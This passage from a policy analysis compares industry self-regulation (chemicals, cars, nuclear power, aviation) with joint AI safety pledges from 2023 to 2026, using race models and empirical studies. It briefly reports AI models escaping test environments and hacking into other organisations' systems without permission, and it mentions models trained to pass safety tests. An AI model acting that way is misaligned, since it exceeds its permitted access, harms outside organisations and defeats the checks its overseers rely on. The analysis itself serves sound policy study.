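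Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that such a move makes society worse off when officials go on to negotiate a voluntary agreement, because the firm bargains under a weaker threat. It makes society better off when officials can only legislate, and makes no difference if they can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing. In the model in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, environmental and industry lobbies fight over the law, and an agreement that improves on the law always emerges. Lyon (2000), however, suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to weak voluntary programmes when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. An agreement of that kind has no real threat behind it, so it will probably achieve little.

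### Self-regulation that forestalls a law

Firms may also act before anyone asks them to. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this in three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers, who buy the product and suffer from the pollution, see that choice and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, while the firms lobby against them. The firms then produce and sell under whatever rules result.

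Suppose a law would give consumers protection worth 60, but organising and lobbying for it would cost them 25, leaving them 35 better off. If the firms voluntarily provide protection worth a little more than 35, the consumers do not organise and the firms avoid a stricter law. If organising costs more than 60, the consumers would not lobby for the law, so the firms offer nothing. If organising costs very little, the firms would have to provide so much protection to prevent it that they may prefer to fight the law.

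Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, consumers gain when firms forestall a law in this way. Voluntary cuts raise the total protection that consumers could obtain if they still lobbied, because the law would add to what the firms have already done. Consumers who then choose not to lobby must therefore be better off than if the firms had done nothing and they had fought for a law. The firms also gain, since otherwise they would not have made the cuts. The proof requires that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

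Maxwell and colleagues compare voluntary cuts with the law that lobbying would have produced. In their model, this law is weaker than the best one because consumers are numerous and tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Firms are likewise tempted to leave voluntary cuts to other firms, so Maxwell and colleagues favour letting them coordinate without fear of antitrust law.

Two assumptions make the result hard to apply to AI pledges. The first is that the voluntary step is binding, for instance because the firm has built it into its production technology. A developer, however, can rewrite a safety policy after the pressure for a law has faded. The second is that the people harmed can organise. Future victims of phishing cannot easily organise or bargain with a developer, so the model predicts that firms will offer them nothing.

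There is some evidence for the model's central mechanism. Maxwell and colleagues looked at releases of 17 toxic chemicals that no law then limited, in American states between 1987 and 1992. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. Membership is a rough measure of the threat of a law, since such groups can also embarrass firms directly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested the political step by running experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, most of all when every company in the industry had joined. (Whether AI pledges have done the same is a separate question.)

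### Sanctioned commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by The Anh Han and three colleagues, makes the best-developed theoretical case for commitments in AI. It extends a race model they introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019).

Two teams compete over a series of development rounds for a prize of 10,000. In each round, a safe team pays a cost of 1 and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is 1.5 in the main example. The teams also share a market benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one team is safe, it earns 0.6 and the unsafe team earns 2.4. The prize is much larger than these sums, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability r.

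Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − r. Leaving aside the small sums per round, safety is better for the teams together when s(1 − r) is below 1. It is harder for safety to spread, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize. Han and colleagues simulate a population in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better, and there safety takes over only when s(1 − r) is below one third. With s at 1.5, this gives three regions:

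| Risk that an unsafe winner loses everything | Better for the teams together | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Only the middle-risk region needs intervention. Han and colleagues first let safe teams punish any unsafe opponent by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher. If punishing slows the punisher only a little and the opponent a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk region, where the teams would do better to go fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator that knew the risk could punish only where it helped, but early in a technology's life nobody knows the risk well enough.

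The alternative is to let teams choose whether to commit. A commitment to be safe stands only if both teams agree to it, and only a team that has committed can be punished. This produces five strategies:

- commit and play safe, but never punish
- commit, play safe and punish a partner who cheats
- commit and cheat
- refuse to commit, but play safe anyway
- refuse to commit and play unsafe

The two honest committing strategies play unsafe if the other team refuses to commit. When the risk is low, open refusal followed by unsafe play takes over, and nobody punishes it. In much of the region between low and high risk, the punishers take over, because teams that refuse gain no advantage over a rival that responds by going fast, and teams that cheat are penalized. When the risk is high, teams play safe without needing a commitment. The results are similar when an outside institution does the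 punishing. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher too much, some cheats survive.

These results depend on the penalties for cheating, and the abstract of the published version describes such commitments as closer to law-enforced regulation than to the usual kind of soft law. Penalties also work only if someone notices the breach. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a related model in which an unsafe team may be found out and lose its market because users stop trusting its product. This mechanism fails when the people at risk are not the users.

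The low-risk region also depends on who bears the disaster, which in the basic model is the unsafe team. If outsiders lose nine dollars for every dollar the unsafe team loses, unsafe development is better for society as a whole only when the risk is below about 3%, instead of 33%. Most of what counts as over-regulation in the basic model would then be sensible protection of outsiders.

### When a disaster hits every developer

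*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an older model that makes the opposite assumption about disasters. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and a disaster leaves all of them with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. More safety slows the team down.

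Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the same scale as safety. If the leader chooses safety S, its rival can overtake only by choosing less than S − 0.2. Whether the rival does so depends on enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)S to the rival, so the rival holds back as long as S is no more than 0.2/e. With complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.25, the limit is 0.8. If the teams are equally able, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

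Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams run a greater risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. This is consistent with the value of observation in repeated games, because their teams choose only once. A team can use what it knows to decide how much safety to cut, but it cannot respond to a rival's breach. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, which is why openness about capabilities helps them.

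A blanket safety rule also does no damage in the Armstrong model. If a regulator made every team fully safe, the most capable team would still win, and the delay wouldn't matter because the model gives no value to finishing sooner. The case against blanket rules in Han's model depends on the benefits of speed, so applying that case to AI requires arguing that those benefits are large compared with the harm to everyone.

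*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model with a shared catastrophe to the White House accord of September 2026. Three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the main scenario, they race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to serve their joint interest, lengthens that period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to 54%.

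The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, though its audits may lead laboratories to take more care. A single laboratory that adopts the slower pace achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The 75% figure comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces an assumed racing speed, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The accord's failure to slow the race depends less on them, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up.

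In all of these race models, the winner gets a large advantage. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the field for relying on that assumption, and points out that companies can also share safety benchmarks or test each other's systems. If several developers can prosper at once, a developer loses less by being a little slower, so a pledge is easier to keep.

### Experiments

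Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of Han's race online. They analysed data from 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Payments per round were the same as in Han's example. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front won a prize, but a winner that had developed unsafely could lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

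The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. For a participant who had just been safe and was level in the race, the odds of being unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. Participants also tended to play less safely when they fell behind. These findings come from exploratory analysis and do not establish causes, but they fit the assumption in both the repeated game and Han's model that players respond to a breach by committing one themselves.

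The participants could see every move their opponent made, which AI developers cannot do, and they could not make promises or punish anyone. The experiment therefore supports the models' explanation of why safety breaks down but does not test whether commitments restore it. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and liability among the things to try next.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game. The models differed widely in how they responded to risk and to their opponents. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and relabelling the two choices could change how they played. Simulations like this are a poor substitute for evidence about how companies behave.

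## What self-regulation did in other industries

Other industries have run voluntary programmes long enough that researchers can compare what companies promised with what they did. Most of the studies are about pollution, which, like phishing, mainly harms outsiders.

All these comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. That can make a useless programme look effective if mainly clean companies join, or a useful one look harmful if companies in trouble do. Emissions may also fall everywhere because of new laws or technology, so a fall among members means little without a comparison with non-members.

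### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in a decade, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash compared the codes of American trade associations and found that such programmes usually arise in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

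Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no emission levels. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

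*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the standard study of the programme. It followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report under federal law. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members.

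Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler analysis they improved more slowly. A second analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, found no significant effect either way, so King and Lenox are cautious about saying the programme did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the total might have thought the programme a great success.

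The study's main weakness is that few firms joined or left after 1990, which gave the second analysis little to work with. Its figures for plant output were also poor. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80, according to an earlier draft of a rival study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Firms that choose to join Responsible Care may already differ from those that don't, so the paper used facts about a firm's other plants to isolate the effect of membership. For example, pressure from local politicians on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If emissions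 at plants like the Louisiana one differ when their firms join for such reasons, membership is the likely cause.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The method fails if, for example, a cleaner process developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The earlier draft covered fewer plants and found an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the paper nor the draft found that the average member had cut its pollution because of the programme.

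The same two researchers got a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69%. When they instead matched each member's plant with a similar plant owned by a non-member, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year. Both estimates favour the programme, but they differ too much for the 69% to be quoted alone.

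One explanation for the difference is that toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours, whereas an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops its production and injures its staff. A company therefore has good reason to use what it learns from other members about preventing explosions. The studies did not test this explanation, but the basic model of care would predict it.

From 2005, the association required its members to obtain certification from outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members and non-members among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 plants over the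 same period and found no significant effect on accidents. A null result can mean that the data were too noisy to reveal a modest benefit, especially for rare events such as accidents. It may also matter what the auditors checked, because a company can have all the right procedures and still emit as much as before.

Auditing has worked better elsewhere. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined how thousands of American factories fared under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires independent certification. The standard attracted factories that were already cleaner than average, and they improved further after adopting it.

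Responsible Care apparently did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had already pointed out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem. This is possible because pollution, unlike overfishing, hurts the companies responsible only to the extent that other people notice and object.

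### Results across many programmes

Responsible Care had unusually weak enforcement, so it may be a poor guide to voluntary programmes in general. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with stricter internal rules improved their members' environmental and financial performance more. This is good evidence that design matters, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the rules, because strict programmes may mostly attract companies that already intend to improve.

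Self-regulation usually has small effects. *Reality Check*, a book of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, found effects ranging from zero to 28%, according to a 2007 summary by its editors in *Resources*. All the energy and climate programmes were under 10%, and most were near 5%. Those with the strongest incentives did only slightly better per member than those with the weakest, but they attracted far more members. Denmark, for example, refunded an energy tax to companies that signed an agreement and made them repay the whole refund if they broke it. Analysts put the resulting savings at 2% to 8%.

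The 28% comes from 33/50, a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up in 1991 to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Its goals were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and releases fell by more than that. But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, and international and federal law was forcing some of the chemicals out of use. A later study left out two chemicals that the Montreal Protocol regulated and found that participation had increased emissions. So even for the best-performing programme in the book, whether participation appears to have reduced or increased emissions depends on which chemicals a study counts.

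*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviewed the research and concluded that voluntary programmes are at best a modest supplement to regulation. The effective ones were generally backed by a credible threat of regulation and by government spending on verifying members' claims. Voluntary programmes were also not especially cheap. In 2006 the EPA spent about $352 million on recruitment, advertising, grants and administration for its own.

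A threat of regulation may get companies to make commitments that they don't keep. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an EPA scheme, which reduces the penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. These sites were more likely to follow through with improvements if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

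This finding may still be compatible with the background-threat theory, in which firms act because they fear a law, even though the two appear to conflict. Direct threats may bring in reluctant companies that do as little as they can, while regular inspection makes it hard for any company to do nothing. Because sites chose whether to commit, some of the difference may be due to managers who were keener from the start. Still, the result for poor compliers is a problem for voluntary schemes, because those companies most need to change their conduct.

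### The European car makers' agreement

Comparing members with non-members cannot show what a law would have done in place of a pledge. Europe came close to testing this with cars. In 1998 the European car makers' association promised the European Commission that new cars sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than the 1995 average of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean makers made similar promises for 2009. The target applied to the industry as a whole, so no company had a target of its own. The Commission had said it would consider legislation if the industry fell short.

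The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, according to the European Environment Agency, so the industry had achieved roughly 70% of the promised cut. The Commission had expected the shortfall and proposed a law in 2007, which the EU adopted in 2009. The law set an average of 130 grams, phased in by 2015, with a separate target for each maker based on the weight of its cars. A maker that missed its target by a wide margin owed €95 per car for each additional gram.

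By 2013 the average was already below 130 grams, and in 2015 it was just under 120. The official figure fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by nearly 5 grams a year over the next seven years. The law probably explains part of the acceleration, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much, because petrol prices also rose, a recession pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and several countries began to tax cars according to their emissions.

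More seriously, the official figures came from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Applying those gaps to the official averages gives about 185 grams on the road in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a fall of about 8%, compared with 30% in the official figures. Carmakers had learned to do well in the test, and a fine that depends on a test result gives them more reason to do so. The EU has since adopted a more realistic test and required new cars to record their actual fuel consumption.

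The binding rule therefore clearly did better than the pledge on the measure both used, but its advantage on the pollution itself was much less clear. AI law could have the same problem if it bases penalties on safety tests that developers can train their models to pass.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the best example of successful self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the companies that ran America's other reactors saw that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*.

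INPO's main tool is peer inspection. About every two years, a team that includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators spends a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch the plant's workers on the job, interview them, read maintenance records and compare what they find with INPO's standards. The team then presents its criticisms to the operator's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5.

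INPO shares the grades within the industry but not with the public. Rees describes an annual meeting at which the chief executives of all the companies saw one another's grades on a screen. This was unpleasant for an executive with a badly graded plant, because the others in the room were the people whose professional opinion mattered most. INPO also accredits training programmes and circulates reports of mishaps, so that plants can learn from one another's near misses.

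Besides wanting to avoid embarrassment, operators have a direct financial interest in how well other operators run their reactors. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Because the insurer is mutual, careful operators help to pay for careless operators' accidents. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation if claims from an accident at any one plant exceed that plant's own cover.

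INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at each site and can shut a plant down. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure from INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, depended on action by the federal regulator, the NRC. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the management did not do enough in response. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the top executives left.

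American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have by running at full power all year, and by the early 2000s about 90%. Emergency shutdowns became rare. Rees credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, and many people in the industry agree.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, and in the late 1990s new electricity markets gave owners another reason to keep their reactors running. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC missed acid eating through the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, only a thin inner lining was left to hold in the coolant.

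Much of INPO's success also came from operators' self-interest. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and many practices that prevent accidents also prevent unexpected shutdowns. INPO helped operators adopt practices that would mostly pay for themselves, and it could rely on a regulator to deal with operators who still refused. Its record is therefore weaker evidence about whether self-regulation reduces harms that cost the company nothing.

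### Binding rules under the same test

Supporters of regulation should have to meet the same standard of evidence, and they can for one kind of rule, workplace safety rules enforced by inspection. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of workplaces in high-injury industries, so differences between workplaces that volunteer and those that don't could not skew the results. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

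This study is better evidence than any of the studies of voluntary programmes, although the effect on injury rates is not much bigger than the effects of the better energy agreements. It covers one state and hazards that inspectors understood well. All the workplaces were subject to the same law, so the study measures what an inspection adds to an existing rule.

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a binding rule can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers in the United States. For decades the FAA has delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who act on the agency's behalf. It lacks the staff to do all the work itself. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that this would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year.

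The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and the FAA's key technical staff did not get a full account of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to let it leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

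A congressional investigation later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who did this delegated work and replied to the survey, 39% perceived potential undue pressure. In Bovens's terms, the FAA was a forum with every power it needed, but much of the account it heard came from people Boeing paid. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. By then Congress had tightened the rules on delegation.

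American airlines became extraordinarily safe during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation. But delegation works badly when the product is new, the company is rushing to match a competitor (as Boeing was with Airbus), and the regulator cannot tell which changes need a closer look. All three conditions are likely to hold for frontier AI.

### How far frontier AI meets the conditions

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which presents Andrew King's research, lists what effective programmes have in common. Campaigners, or a government that may regulate, can put pressure on members from outside the industry. An impartial party, often from outside, checks compliance. Members have a place to debate and revise the rules. In the nuclear case, members are also few and share a reputation.

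Frontier AI has few firms. Only a dozen developers had published safety policies by 2025, compared with a few dozen nuclear operators when INPO began and well over a hundred chemical companies in Responsible Care. But the nuclear operators hardly competed. Most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so an operator that spent more on safety lost no customers to its neighbour and could let the neighbour's engineers into its plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. They are also spread over several countries. Wildeford's list of developers that published policies around the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit includes G42, from the United Arab Emirates.

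AI developers share a reputation only in part. A catastrophe that investigators traced to one company's model would probably bring demands for restrictions on all of them. But everyday failures can benefit rivals, because a customer who loses faith in one chatbot can switch to another. Nuclear operators could not profit from Three Mile Island in this way. They also had to help pay for one another's accidents, whereas AI developers have no comparable scheme. Even where AI companies do share a reputation, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program suggests that they may find it cheaper to improve the industry's image than its conduct.

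Breaches are hard to see. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions, and they doubted that such a study was possible in many other industries. A phishing message is not labeled with the model that wrote it, and outsiders see little of a developer's safety testing. Independent auditors could help detect breaches without exposing secrets to competitors, and the September 2026 accord provides for audits. The experience with chemical certification raises the question of whether these auditors will examine the models or only the company's procedures.

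A nuclear accident that released little radiation gave the industry time to reform. Wildeford argues that the AI industry may not get that time. A dam usually shows signs of stress before it fails, he writes, but by the time a powerful AI system behaves unexpectedly, people may no longer be able to contain it.

Frontier AI also lacks a regulator with the NRC's powers to enter a control room and close the plant. No American agency licenses frontier models, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and to order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. To use these powers well, the Commission will need enough expert staff to avoid relying, as the FAA did, on what the company chooses to tell it.

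## What the joint AI pledges promise and who can check them

Governments have asked AI developers for joint safety promises several times since 2023. Three of these pledges cover most of the leading American developers: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House accord of September 2026. None of them gives an outside body the power to penalise a company. They differ more in what a company has to show outsiders, which is less under the 2026 accord than under the older two pledges.

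### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023, as listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangerous abilities
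- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to copy a model
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways to mark sound and images that AI has made
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fall short
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks
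- build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept some of these promises, such as publishing a report on its latest model. It is much harder to tell whether a company told the government everything it knew about a dangerous ability, and a company could hardly break the last promise.

The scope was also narrower than the list suggests. The July version's model-specific promises applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as GPT-4. The promises to test and report concerned public releases, so a company could use an untested model internally and still keep its word. That gap probably seemed minor in 2023, but it leaves other organisations with little protection from models that cause harm before release. By the time of the 2026 accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in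 which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. The White House announced at the same time that it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, so the companies faced at least some of the threat of regulation that the pollution models rely on. President Biden signed the order that October, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

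### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at first, including developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to set thresholds, the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

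Neither White House pledge contains anything so demanding. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies agreed to take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when advice is appropriate.

In the part of the Seoul text on being "accountable" for safe development, the companies promise to maintain internal accountability frameworks and to assign staff and money to them. This is accountability as a virtue, and it gives nobody outside the company a right to question the company. A later clause commits each company to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in judging its risks and its adherence to its own policy, so a company that involves none of them can keep this promise by saying so.

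The companies also promised public transparency, except where publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, and again each company judges this for itself. Even so, the Seoul commitments led many developers to write down their policies, which outsiders can compare with what the companies later do. Researchers have since scored companies on this.

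### The accord of September 2026

Six people signed the White House accord alongside Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time. News reports call the one-page text both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so the title does not limit the accord to some future kind of AI.

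Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full:

1. Internal controls track what models can do and whether they behave as their developer wants, both in training and in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
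2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer closes the gap in the 2023 testing promises because it applies both during training and after release. The external auditor also improves on the outside testers of 2023, who looked for dangerous abilities in models but did not have to examine how the company managed them.

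Reports of the accord differ on how firm its language is. In Mascellino's account, companies "should" establish the four layers. Webindia123 says that they "must", while The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) says that the accord "asked" and "urged" them to. The accord is a promise even if its wording is "should", which normally expresses a recommendation, because the signatories close by saying that their companies are committed to these steps whether or not anyone requires them. The promise is vague, however, and originally had no dates.

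The more serious weakness is that the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and both the internal team and the external auditor are to assess whether those controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a developer installs a filter that it expects to stop 60% of requests for phishing messages. If the filter stops 60%, it is operating as intended and the auditor can approve it. The accord does not require anyone to ask whether 60% is good enough for the people who receive the other messages.

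The table puts the five accountability questions to all three pledges.

| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The company | The company, which assigns roles internally | The company, with a board committee in charge of oversight |
| To whom? | No particular forum | No particular forum; governments receive some details "as appropriate" | A committee of its own board |
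| Must it inform and explain? | It promises public reports on major new models | It promises to publish its policy, with exceptions for secrets | Teams and auditors report to the committee; no promise to publish |
| Can the forum judge it by a standard that it cannot rewrite? | No | No, the company sets the thresholds | No, the company decides what its controls are for |
| What can happen to it? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty, though it promises to stop in the extreme case | No stated penalty, though the committee is to see that it fixes problems |

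The 2026 accord is the only one of the three that names a forum, which is a committee of independent directors inside the company. Independent directors don't manage the company, but they owe their legal duties mainly to it and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh the interests of other people the business affects. Those people still can't sue the directors for weighing their interests badly. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who would sit on the committee.

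A board committee can still make a difference. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee safety. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. Directors who ignore an auditor's warning may face similar claims, which gives them a personal reason to act. But the settlement was paid to Boeing, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, and the families of the dead had to bring their own cases.

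Managers can overrule the internal checking team. Basu recounts that, on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the following week. One of them believed the reason was their concern for safety, though the event is disputed. The accord calls for companies to "empower" the internal team, but it has no rule to protect a member who gives unwelcome news.

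### What "morally binding" adds

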